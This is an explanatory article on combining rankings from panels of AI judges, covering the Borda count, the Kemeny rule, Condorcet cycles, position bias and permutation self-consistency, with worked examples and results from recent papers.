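# Combining rankings from several AI judges: the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and the cost of greedy approximations

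## What is being combined: judges, rankings and disagreement

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same things into one. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, and dates back to eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about who should win an election with more than two candidates. People who test and train AI systems now have the same problem when they ask several language models to rank the same answers and the models return different orders.

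Social choice theory offers two well-known rules for combining rankings. The Borda count adds up each item's positions across the judges' rankings. The Kemeny rule, proposed by the mathematician John Kemeny, picks the ranking that disagrees with the judges on the fewest pairs of items. Finding that ranking can take very long when there are many items, so people often use a faster method that comes close, and the concern is how many more disagreements the resulting ranking has.

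### AI judges and panels

An *AI judge* is a language model that compares, scores or ranks the outputs of other models. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a judge is usually asked for a score on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a pick from several options. Comparisons of two answers can also be extended to whole lists. AI judges are attractive because human experts are slow and expensive, and the older automatic metrics mostly count overlapping words, so they miss much of what makes a text good.

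The people who run the judging often want a ranking at the end, whatever form the question to the judges takes. Leaderboards are the plainest case, and *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) notes that people commonly read benchmarks as rankings even when they produce scores. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), the models rank one another's answers and a voting rule merges the rankings. Sometimes only the top of the ranking matters, as when a system generates several answers and shows the user one of them. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compares such systems with ones that merge the answers, using a panel of different models as the judge.

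The less familiar case is training by reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to the same query and a reward for each answer determines which behaviour the training strengthens. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that absolute scores make poor rewards for long, open-ended answers, because many answers to one query get nearly the same score and the same score may mean different things on different queries. They entered eight answers per query into repeated tournaments, with an AI judge picking the winners, and turned the accumulated wins into rewards. After the second pass through the training data, their best version scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, against 50.71 for the best method that used absolute scores. The tournament's design mattered a lot, since their weakest version scored 46.04 at the same stage.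 *ArenaRL* (2026) applies a similar tournament to AI agents.

When a single AI judge ranks models, the result can depend on which judge is used. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then had the same five models score all the answers. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B came last on the panel's average but tied for first under its own scoring. When a single judge drawn at random did all the scoring, the top model differed from the panel's top model in 51 percent of 5,000 repetitions. Spreading the same number of judge calls across all five judges reduced this to 27 percent. These percentages measure disagreement with the panel's average, which may itself be wrong. The problem was smaller on MindEval, a test of mental-health support, where using one judge changed the top model in only 20 percent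 of repetitions.

A *panel* is a set of judges whose rankings are combined, in the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes, which then partly cancel. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four model families all favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A mixed panel at least sets these preferences against each other. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that groups of judges were less biased than single judges when rating sentiment and toxicity, and that going from one judge to two helped most. But the mistakes overlap heavily, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

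### Rankings, pairwise counts and majorities

There are m judges and n things to be judged, called *items*. A *ranking* orders all n items from best to worst, without ties. It must also be consistent, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Judges that compare two answers at a time are often inconsistent in this way, as *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes, but we assume for now that every judge gives a proper ranking.

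Here is a panel small enough to check by hand. Five judges rank four answers:

| Judges | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, D, A |

The *pairwise count* for one item against another is the number of judges that place the first above the second. Three judges place A above B and two place B above A, so the count for A against B is 3 and the count for B against A is 2. Four items make six pairs, and the whole panel fits into one table, where each entry counts the judges that place the row's item above the column's item:

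| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 | 5 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | – | 5 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

So A beats B, C and D by 3 to 2 each. B beats C and D by 5 to 0, and C beats D by the same count. The *margin* of one item over another is the number of judges who rank it higher minus the number who rank it lower. A's margin over each of its rivals is 1, and B's margin over C is 5.

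Now draw a dot for each item and an arrow from each item to every item that it beats by majority. This is the *majority graph*. In the example, A has arrows to B, C and D, B has arrows to C and D, and C has an arrow to D. The drawing leaves out the size of the margins, so the arrow from A to B looks just like the arrow from B to C, although one judge's change of mind could reverse the first and not the second. (With an even number of judges a pair can split equally. The margin is then zero and there is no arrow.)

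An item that beats every other item by majority is a *Condorcet winner*, as A is here. There can never be two, since each would have to beat the other, and sometimes there is none. A Condorcet winner need not have many first places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which the Condorcet winner has six first places. The candidate with the most first places, eight, loses to each of the others by 13 to 8.

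In the five-judge example, A beats every other item, but only by three judges to two. If one of the first three judges switched to the other ranking, A would lose to every other item by the same score. Two judges put A last, whereas no judge puts B lower than second. Condorcet and Borda would disagree about whether A should win, because Condorcet cared about how many contests an item wins, while Borda also cared about the size of its wins and losses. The two rules reflect this difference, so on these five rankings the Borda count puts B first and the Kemeny rule puts A first.

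### Kendall distance and Kendall's tau

Pairwise counts describe a whole panel. Two rankings can be compared by their *Kendall distance*, which is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite order. The distance between A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A is 3, because the rankings disagree on A and B, A and C, and A and D. The Kendall distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. In this example, A moves down past B, then C, then D.

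The distance is 0 for identical rankings. It reaches its maximum, n(n − 1)/2, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, because the two then order every pair differently.

Research papers more often report *Kendall's tau*, written τ, which is a correlation and runs the other way: 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. If P is the number of all pairs, n(n − 1)/2, and d is the Kendall distance, then P − d pairs agree and d disagree, which gives

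τ = (P − 2d)/P = 1 − 2d/P, and in the other direction d = P(1 − τ)/2.

For the two rankings in the example, P is 6 and d is 3, so τ is 0, which means the rankings agree on half the pairs. The same distance gives a higher τ when there are more items. In the average MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues report, Llama as judge ranks the top three models Claude, Gemini, GPT, and GPT as judge ranks them in the reverse order. Both judges put Llama fourth and Qwen fifth. The distance is again 3, but five items make ten pairs, so τ is 0.4.

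The formula assumes that neither ranking has ties. Many papers use a variant, tau-b, which corrects for ties and gives the same value when there are none.

Turning a tau back into a number of pairs makes it easier to see what is at stake. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and had five AI judges decide each of them again. They then ranked the nine systems involved once from the human votes and once from each judge's verdicts. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so each tau converts directly:

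| Source of the ranking | τ with the human ranking | Pairs in opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.778 | 4 |

Before seeing the results, Han and Kim decided to count rankings as stable across judges if the median tau was above 0.8. That allows at most three reversed pairs, but the median judge reversed six. The majority vote did better than three of the judges and worse than the other two, so a panel does not always beat its best member. The vote pooled the verdicts on each comparison before ranking, so it does not test a rule for combining finished rankings. Han and Kim read a small distance from the human ranking only as a sign that a judge's preferences resemble those of Arena's voters,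 not as proof that the judge is right.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

In the majority graph of the five-judge example, every arrow points down the list when the items are in the order A, B, C, D. A majority graph can have no such order even with only three judges and three items. Condorcet gave an example of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) works through it pair by pair.

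| Judge | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Judges 1 and 3 place A above B, judges 1 and 2 place B above C, and judges 2 and 3 place C above A. Each majority is 2 to 1, and together they form a *cycle*, even though each judge's own ranking is consistent. There is no Condorcet winner, and any order the panel could publish overrules a majority on at least one pair.

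Cycles also make the outcome depend on factors unrelated to quality. Suppose the panel runs a knockout in which two items meet first and the winner faces the third. If A and B start, A wins, then loses to C. If B and C start, B wins, then loses to A. If A and C start, C wins, then loses to B. The item that sits out the first round always wins the knockout. Yang and colleagues shuffle their training answers and repeat the tournament, which spreads this advantage among the items but does not remove the cycle.

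Cycles occur in practice, at least with AI judges. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports them in 22 to 41 percent of the collections of AI-judge comparisons in its nine cohorts.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two items, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a single order (even with ties allowed) and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the rule follows the judges wherever they all agree, does not let one fixed judge dictate the result, and orders any two items only by how the judges rank those two.

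Deciding each pair by majority satisfies the last condition but can produce a cycle. The Borda count and the Kemeny rule always produce an order, but where the judges rank a third item can change the order of two others.

Choosing a rule therefore takes an argument about what the rule is for. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of argument. One starts from properties that the combined ranking ought to have. The other treats each judge's ranking as a noisy reading of a true order and looks for the order that makes the readings most likely. This makes more sense for mathematical proofs than for poems. They add a test that needs no true order. It splits the judges at random into two halves, applies each candidate rule to both halves, and keeps the rule whose two results have the smallest Kendall distance on average. The test rewards stability,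 but a rule that always ranks items alphabetically is perfectly stable, so the test only helps in choosing among rules that are already sensible.

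## Collecting rankings from AI judges

An AI judge can produce a ranking in three ways. It can rank the whole list at once, compare every pair of items, or score each item separately so that the scores can be sorted. The costs differ a great deal, as this table shows for one judge:

| Task given to the judge | Calls for n items | Calls for 8 items | How ties arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 1 | Rarely, because the reply is an ordered list |
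| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2, or twice that with both orders | 28 or 56 | The judge answers "tie", or the winner changes with the order |
| Score each item | n | 8 | Two items get the same number |

Asking a judge to rank the whole list at once takes the fewest calls, and the reply can't contain a cycle because it is already an order. But this also hides inconsistency, since the list doesn't reveal whether the judge would contradict itself on separate pairs. The reply may also leave an item out or name one twice. When a list is too long for one prompt, many systems rank a window of items at the end, then slide the window towards the front, which takes more calls.

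Comparing two items at a time is easier for the judge, but 100 items make 4,950 pairs. A sorting algorithm such as merge sort needs only a few hundred comparisons, because it skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. Sorting therefore can't show whether the judge would have contradicted itself on the skipped pairs.

Scores can't form a cycle either, but they are coarse. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10, any eleven items must include a tie, and in practice ties appear with far fewer items because judges use only part of the scale. Software can also add errors. In *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the scoring program records a 5 whenever it can't read the judge's score, which puts the answer in the middle of the ranking regardless of its quality.

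Liu and colleagues also compared the three methods as sources of reward in reinforcement learning, training the same model, Qwen3-14B, with the same judge each time. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the model got 49.1 before training, 48.4 after training on scores, 49.4 on lists and 51.6 on pairs. Repeated runs varied by about a point. But on the first turn of MT-Bench, training on scores did best. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-72B pick the best of ten answers to each question. Over five benchmarks it averaged 53.1 when it compared pairs and 52.2 when it saw all ten answers together, though the list did better on two of the five. Pairs seem to have a small advantage, but ten answers make 45 pairs, and the same number of calls could instead produce many rankings of the whole list.

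### Position bias

*Position bias* is the effect of an item's place in the prompt on the judge's verdict. It is easiest to see with pairs. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two baby names, two numbers or two fictional cities. They showed every pair in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the baby name shown first 82 percent of the time. A judge that ignored the order would pick the first name in exactly one of the two orders, so swapping the names must have changed the winner in at least 64 percent of cases.

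Position bias is hard to correct with a fixed adjustment because it varies by topic. GPT-5 Mini picked the first-listed baby name 51 percent of the time, which is almost no bias, but the first-listed city only 39 percent of the time. Position probably has more influence on questions of taste like these than on maths problems. The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes.

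A list of 25 items has too many possible orders to try them all. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) measured how much the order of the input affects *rerankers*, models that reorder a shortlist made by a faster system. They gave three small models (3 to 7 billion parameters) shortlists of films or books and shuffled each shortlist 20 times. They read each ranking from the probabilities the model assigned to the item labels, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and all variation came from the shuffling.

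They then tried three remedies. The table gives the average agreement between rankings of the same 25 items, across the three models and two datasets.

| Method | Passes through the model | τ between shuffles | Pairs in opposite order, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the list once | 1 | 0.58–0.70 | 45–63 |
| Rank three shuffled lists and combine them by the Borda count | 3 | 0.72–0.80 | 30–42 |
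| Pick the top item, remove it, reshuffle the rest and repeat | 25 | 0.76–0.83 | 25–35 |
| Correct for position effects measured beforehand | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.06–0.12 | 131–141 |

The last row is surprising because, in the setting that Bito and colleagues plotted, this correction made the bias look smaller. Items from every part of the prompt reached the top five about equally often, yet two shuffles of one list gave almost unrelated rankings. So checking that items from each position reach the top equally often isn't enough. Shuffling the same list and comparing the results is a better test.

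The same method also had the highest hit rate in all six settings, so its top five most often included an item the user went on to choose. A ranking can be unstable further down and still have something useful near the top. Such a ranking may be acceptable for a recommender, but it is a poor basis for a leaderboard.

### Permutation self-consistency

If position bias pushes different items up or down in each shuffle, combining several shuffled runs should cancel part of it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, turned this idea into a method called *permutation self-consistency*:

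1. Shuffle the items and put them in the prompt, leaving the instructions unchanged.
2. Record the model's ranking.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, 20 times in their experiments.
4. Return the Kemeny ranking of the 20 results.

The 20 runs act as a panel, although they all come from one model.

A small case shows why this can work. Suppose the right order is A, B, C, and a model always puts the item in the middle of the prompt last but orders the other two correctly. There are six ways to arrange the prompt:

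| Item in the middle | Arrangements | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B, C, A |
| B | 2 | A, C, B |
| C | 2 | A, B, C |

Only two of the six rankings are right, but A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each by 4 to 2. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking has fewer disagreements, and the method returns the right answer.

The method would fail if the model had a bias that shuffling doesn't affect. If the model favors long answers, for example, the longest answer ranks too high in all six arrangements, and so also in the combined ranking. Tang and colleagues prove that their method finds the true order given enough runs, but the proof assumes that each run orders a random subset of the items correctly and the others at random. This assumption excludes a bias toward length that all the runs share.

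They tested seven models on three sorting tasks that have a correct answer, with 100 examples each: ordering ten arithmetic expressions by value, ordering ten words alphabetically, and unscrambling the sentences of a maths problem. The combined ranking beat the typical single run for every model on every task. Here are the results for arithmetic, where ten items make 45 pairs:

| Model | τ, typical single run | τ, 20 runs combined | Wrong pairs, out of 45 |
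|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.347 | 0.529 | from 14.7 to 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.640 | 0.752 | from 8.1 to 5.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.835 | 0.896 | from 3.7 to 2.3 |

Tang and colleagues also had models rank passages from a search engine by relevance. When GPT-4 ranked 20 passages in one call, the method raised its score out of 100 for the quality of the top ten from 73.2 to 76.9 on one test set and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another. On the same search engine's results, the method slightly lowered the scores of RankVicuna, a model whose training already made it less sensitive to order. Five runs gave about two thirds of the gain from twenty, so most users could do fewer than twenty. Making the model's output more random without shuffling the list didn't help.

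These results are from 2023, and the gains were already smaller for models that sorted well to begin with. The three-pass method that Bito and colleagues tested uses the same idea, but with the Borda count instead of the Kemeny rule. It made the rankings more stable in all six settings, but the hit rate changed by between −0.8 and +1.6 percentage points. For a current model, combining rankings should therefore make the result more stable and may also make it better.

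Shuffled lists also provide pairwise counts with few calls. Ranking three shuffled lists of ten items takes three calls and gives three comparisons of each of the 45 pairs. Asking about every pair separately, in both orders, takes 90 calls and gives only two comparisons of each pair, although the prompts are shorter.

### How often one judge contradicts itself

A single judge's pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, and published rates vary widely. Liu and colleagues took sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, a test for judges, and found cycles in 5.0 percent of the sets with GPT-5.2 as judge and 8.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each question and found cycles for 64 percent of the programming questions in HumanEval and 38 percent of the problems in MATH.

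Much of this gap may come from the number of answers. A cycle needs at least three items, and four answers contain only 4 possible triples, while ten contain 120. The effect can be calculated for a judge that has a fixed order but reverses each pair with probability q, independently of the other pairs. Its verdicts are free of cycles exactly when they match some ranking. A ranking at Kendall distance d from the judge's own order differs from it on d of the P pairs, so the judge's verdicts match that ranking with probability q^d × (1 − q)^(P − d). Adding this up over all rankings gives the probability of no cycle.

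Four items make six pairs, and the numbers of rankings at distances 0 to 6 are 1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1. With q = 0.02, the sum is 0.942, so about 6 percent of four-item sets contain a cycle. For ten items the sum is 0.485, so about 52 percent contain one. A judge that errs on one pair in fifty would therefore have cycle rates within both published ranges. This means the rates can't be compared directly, but it doesn't prove that the judges were equally good, because real errors aren't independent. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 8 to 12 items, 10 percent random errors produced a cycle in about 95 percent of cases.

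Ties also affect the cycle rate. In both papers a tie adds no arrow to the graph, so a judge that often answers "tie" has fewer chances to produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B two prompts with the same criteria. The first asked for a winner wherever possible, and the second asked for a tie in any case of doubt. The cycle rate was lower with the second prompt, at 2.3 percent instead of 5.7, but accuracy also fell, from 82.0 to 76.8 percent.

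The definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues allow at most one arrow between two answers. Hu and colleagues draw an arrow for each direction in which an answer has won, so two answers form a loop if a judge compares them twice and picks a different winner each time. Hu and colleagues' ten answers all came from one model, Llama 3 70B, so many were probably close in quality, whereas each RewardBench 2 set has one answer chosen as best and three rejected ones.

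A fairer measure is the share of triples that form a cycle. For the imaginary judge, this share is q(1 − q), or about 2 percent when q is 0.02, however many items there are. It is also easy to compute when the judge has compared every pair without ties. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. With n items, the number of triples that form a cycle is therefore the total number of triples, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all items.

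*Can LLMs Rank?* applied this count to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which compared homeless households by their need for help, and emergency patients by urgency. On a scale from 0 (as many cycles as possible) to 1 (no cycles), the models scored from 0.79 to 0.93, which means that about 2 to 5 percent of triples formed cycles. As the number of cases grew, this share stayed about the same. If the models had erred only on nearly equal cases, the share should have fallen, because triples of nearly equal cases become rarer in a longer list. So the models probably also made mistakes on pairs that should have been easy.

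A judge whose comparisons contain fewer cycles can still produce a less stable ranking. For families seeking housing, Llama scored higher than Qwen for consistency (0.87 against 0.79), but when *Can LLMs Rank?* repeated the procedure with a new sample of pairs, Qwen's two rankings agreed more closely (τ of 0.93, against 0.88 for Llama). Scattered errors can cancel out when each item appears in many comparisons.

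Another measure is the *minimum feedback arc set*, the smallest set of verdicts that must be removed for the rest to fit a single ranking. Blumer and colleagues estimated its size with a greedy method, so the true minimum may be smaller. After a majority vote over 50 wordings of the question, the set they found contained 7 percent of the verdicts for baby names, 9 percent for cities and 17 percent for numbers. The range was much wider for single wordings, from 0.2 percent when the model was asked which of two numbers it would "put first" to a third when it was asked which it would "personally fancy".

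The 0.2 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the model was only sorting numbers by size. These figures also include position bias. Each pair was judged in both orders, so if the winner changes with the order, one of the two verdicts always contradicts the ranking, even when there are no cycles of three or more items.

### Ties, partial lists and missing comparisons

A tie between two items can count as half a vote for each or as no vote at all, and the margin between them is the same either way. Breaking ties alphabetically or by item number changes the margin and favours the same items every time. If a method needs a strict order, breaking ties at random is safer.

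Partial lists need more care because an item can be missing for two reasons. If a judge received ten answers and listed its top three, the other seven belong below those three. If it received only three of the ten, its list gives no information about the other seven.

Having each judge rank only part of the list can save a lot of work. *LLMs Judge Themselves* had six models rank one another's answers, and in one version of the experiment each model ranked only three of the six. An *expander graph* determined which three. In this kind of network, each point has few links but no large group of points is nearly cut off from the rest, so even two items that no judge compared directly are connected through others. Ranking three items instead of six reduced the total number of pairwise verdicts from 90 to 18, or just over one per pair on average. The combined rankings still matched the human ranking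 from Chatbot Arena about as well as they did with full rankings on every benchmark. A test with 60 models would be stronger, because with only six, almost any balanced way of dividing the work connects them well.

Missing items cause different problems for the two families of rules. Suppose three judges would all rank four answers A, B, C, D, but each sees only three of them. Give each answer one point for every answer placed below it:

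| Judge | Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | B, C, D | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B, C, D | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **5** | **2** | **0** |

B wins by a wide margin and A only ties with C, although every judge would have put A first. A lost points because two judges never saw it. The pairwise counts avoid this error. A beats B and C by 1 to 0, B beats C by 3 to 0, and B and C each beat D by 2 to 0. No judge ranked both A and D, so that entry stays empty. Every recorded count favors the item that should rank higher, and A, B, C, D is the only ranking that agrees with all of them.

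Dividing each answer's total by the number of judges that saw it fixes this example, since A then averages 2 and B about 1.7, but the average still depends on which other answers it was compared with. If judge 1 had seen A, C and D instead, B would have been compared only with C and D, and A and B would both average 2.

Pairwise counts also become less reliable when they include few comparisons, because each count then depends more on a single judge. In a simulation with 30 items, *Can LLMs Rank?* found that two rankings based on separate samples of a fifth of the pairs agreed with a τ of only about 0.55. The counts also become biased if items go missing because of their quality. When a judge's reply breaks off before the end of the list, the missing items are mostly the ones it would have ranked last, and treating them as unseen leaves their losses out of the counts.

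## Combining the rankings with the Borda count

The Borda count gives an item one point for every item that a judge ranks below it, then adds up the points from all the judges. An item at rank r in a list of n has n − r items below it, so

Borda score = (n − rank with judge 1) + (n − rank with judge 2) + … + (n − rank with judge m).

The item with the highest score comes first. With four items, first place is worth 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place nothing. In the five-judge example, three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A:

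| Item | Points from judges 1, 2 and 3 | Points from judges 4 and 5 | Borda score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 3 | 2 × 0 | 9 | 2.2 |
| B | 3 × 2 | 2 × 3 | 12 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 | 2.6 |
| D | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 | 3.6 |

The combined ranking is B, A, C, D. A beats every other item by majority and still comes second.

The pairwise counts are enough to compute the Borda scores. A's row in the table is 3, 3, 3, which adds up to 9, and B's row is 2, 5, 5, which adds up to 12. An item's row sum always equals its Borda score, because both count how often a judge placed some other item below it. A leaderboard sorted by average rank also has the same order as the Borda count, since the Borda score is m × (n − average rank).

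Adding up margins instead of counts is a third way to get the same order. According to *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026), the sum of an item's margins is twice its Borda score minus m(n − 1). For A, B, C and D the sums are 3, 9, −1 and −11. The sums across all items always add up to zero, so a positive sum means an above-average score. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so it scores above average and can never come last. For the same reason, an item that loses to every other item can never come first.

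The Borda count depends only on the pairwise counts, so the judges don't have to be consistent. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gives each of them one win. Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* extends the theory of the Borda count to such judges. This is useful for AI judges that compare two answers at a time.

### Ties and missing items

If a judge ties two items, each gets half a point for the other. Suppose a judge ranks A first, ties B and C for second, and ranks D last. A gets 3 points, B and C get 1.5 each, and D gets none. The total is 6, the same as for a ranking without ties. Giving both B and C the 2 points for second place would raise the total to 7, so this judge would hand out more points than a judge with no ties.

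The same idea covers items that a judge did not compare. Potyka, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Knowledge Extraction from Large Language Models using Social Choice Theory*, use a version called *Partial Borda*, which gives an item two points for each item below it and one for each item it can't be compared with, double the values used here. They cite a proof that, among rules that score an item by a weighted sum of these two counts, only this one and its rescalings give every judge the same total number of points to hand out.

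If a judge ranks only its top three of ten items, the other seven tie for the remaining places. The ranked items get 9, 8 and 7 points, and each of the others gets 3, the average of the remaining scores, 0 to 6.

Half points help less when a judge never saw an item. In the earlier example with missing items, one judge ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, D, although all three would have put A first. With half a point for every missing comparison, A gets 5.5 points, B 6.5, C 3.5 and D 2.5. A no longer ties with C, but it still loses to B, because half a point treats an unseen item as average.

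### The number of places between two items

The Borda count takes into account how many places apart each judge ranks A and B, while a majority vote counts only which of the two each judge prefers. In the five-judge example, three judges rank A one place above B, and two rank B three places above A. B gains 6 points on A from those two judges and loses 3 points from the other three, so it finishes 3 points ahead.

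Whether this is a strength depends on whether places in a ranking measure anything. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that they do, with an example restated here for 100 judges. If 45 judges rank A, C, B and 55 rank B, A, C, then A gets 145 points, B 110 and C 45. If the 45 judges then move C to last place, A still has 145 points, but B has 155 and wins, even though every judge ranks A and B in the same order as before.

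The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two items should depend only on how the judges rank those two. Maskin thinks the condition is too strict. Suppose one of the items A, B and C is high in quality, one is middling and one is low, but we don't know which is which. If C lies between A and B, then A and B are the high and low items; otherwise one of them is the middling item and the gap between them is smaller. So a judge that ranks C between A and B probably rates A and B further apart.

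Maskin proposes a weaker condition, under which the order of two items may also depend on how many items each judge puts between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets this condition and a few other conditions that almost every voting rule meets.

The argument assumes that nothing is known in advance about which items are good or alike. It is weaker when five of the AI answers being ranked are paraphrases of one another, because placing all five between A and B gives little more evidence than placing one there. The Borda count also gives every step in rank equal weight, as Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues point out in *VOTE’N’RANK*. The step from second to first place counts as much as the step from tenth to ninth, even if the user will see only the winner.

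### Young's conditions

In 1974 H. Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule for choosing a winner that meets four conditions, which Goto and Nakada restate:

- **Neutrality:** renaming the items changes only the names in the result.
- **Consistency:** if two separate panels choose the same winner, the combined panel chooses it too.
- **Faithfulness:** with a single judge, that judge's first choice wins.
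- **Cancellation:** if the judges split equally on every pair, all items tie.

Consistency is the demanding one, and it conflicts with majority rule. Suppose six judges join the five in the example. Two rank A, C, B, D, two rank C, B, A, D, and two rank B, A, C, D. The new judges place A, B and C first twice, second twice and third twice each, so each gets 12 more points. With all eleven judges, the Borda scores are 24 for B, 21 for A, 19 for C and 2 for D, so the order stays the same.

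The six new judges change the Condorcet winner from A to B. Four of them prefer B to A, so B now beats A by 6 to 5. B also beats C by 7 to 4 and D by 11 to 0. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner would therefore choose A with the first five judges and B with all eleven. But the six new judges treat A, B and C symmetrically, so a neutral rule applied to those six alone must let A, B and C tie. Consistency then requires A to win overall.

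Supporters of the Borda count see this as a reason to distrust majorities, since a perfectly balanced group shouldn't change the winner. Critics reply that the group isn't balanced between A and B, because it ranks B over A by 4 to 2. Its majorities form a cycle, with B over A, A over C and C over B, and the two sides disagree about whether a cycle is a tie or three separate pieces of evidence.

### How weak items and hostile judges change the result

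B's lead in the five-judge example depends entirely on C and D, which all five judges rank below B. Here are the scores as the list grows:

| Items in the list | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | – | – | A |
| A, B and C | 6 | 7 | 2 | – | B |
| A, B, C and D | 9 | 12 | 7 | 2 | B |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although all five judges rank C directly below B. Judges might rank C this way if it were a slightly worse copy of B, so a developer could raise its system's score by also entering a weaker version of it.

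Near-copies are common among AI answers even when nobody is trying to cheat, because a language model often produces the same answer in many wordings (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes a remedy, developed for training on preferences, that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close. For a short list, merging obvious duplicates before the judging is probably simpler.

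Rofin and colleagues measured how often new items change the order. They treated each task in a benchmark as a judge, started with two systems and added the others one by one. A new system changed the Borda order about 8 times per run on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with 30 systems, and about 5 times on its successor SuperGLUE, with 22 systems. The order under the Copeland rule, which ranks items by majority contests won minus contests lost, changed about 3 times on GLUE and once on SuperGLUE. But the Copeland rule left six systems tied on GLUE, while the Borda count left none.

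Eliminating items one at a time removes some of this dependence. The Baldwin rule drops the item with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats. In the example it drops D, then C, and finally B, which loses to A by 3 to 2. The Nanson rule drops every item whose score is average or below, unless all of them tie. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so neither rule can eliminate it. However, Goto and Nakada show that rules of this kind are not fully consistent.

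A single judge can also change the winner under the Borda count. Suppose two judges rank A, B, C, D and a third ranks B, A, C, D. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third judge moves A to the bottom, A drops to 6 points and B wins, although two of the three judges still prefer A to B. The effect grows with the length of the list. With 20 items, one judge who puts B first and A last gives B a 19-point lead over A, enough to outweigh 18 judges who put A directly above B.

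This gives a judge a reason to misreport its ranking, but an AI judge can distort the combined ranking just as much without any strategy. It may put an answer last because it misreads the answer or has a strong bias against its format. Checking for items that one judge ranks far lower than all the other judges do would catch many such cases.

### Recovering a true order from noisy judges

The Borda count needs only one addition per judge and item, and anyone can check which judge gave which points. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, chose it for ranking language systems partly because it is fast and produces a ranking whose Kemeny cost is at most five times the lowest possible. They also cite results showing that it needs few rankings to find the true order under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which a ranking becomes less likely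 with every pair it reverses.

A simpler model shows why this works. Suppose that each judge compares every pair of the n items and picks the better one with probability p, independently of all other comparisons. Each judge then gives the item with true rank r an expected p(n − r) + (1 − p)(r − 1) points. The expected scores of neighbours in the true order differ by 2p − 1 points per judge, so the better item has the higher expected score whenever p is above one half. This gap in total points grows in proportion to the number of judges, but its random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so with enough judges the Borda count is very likely to recover the true order.

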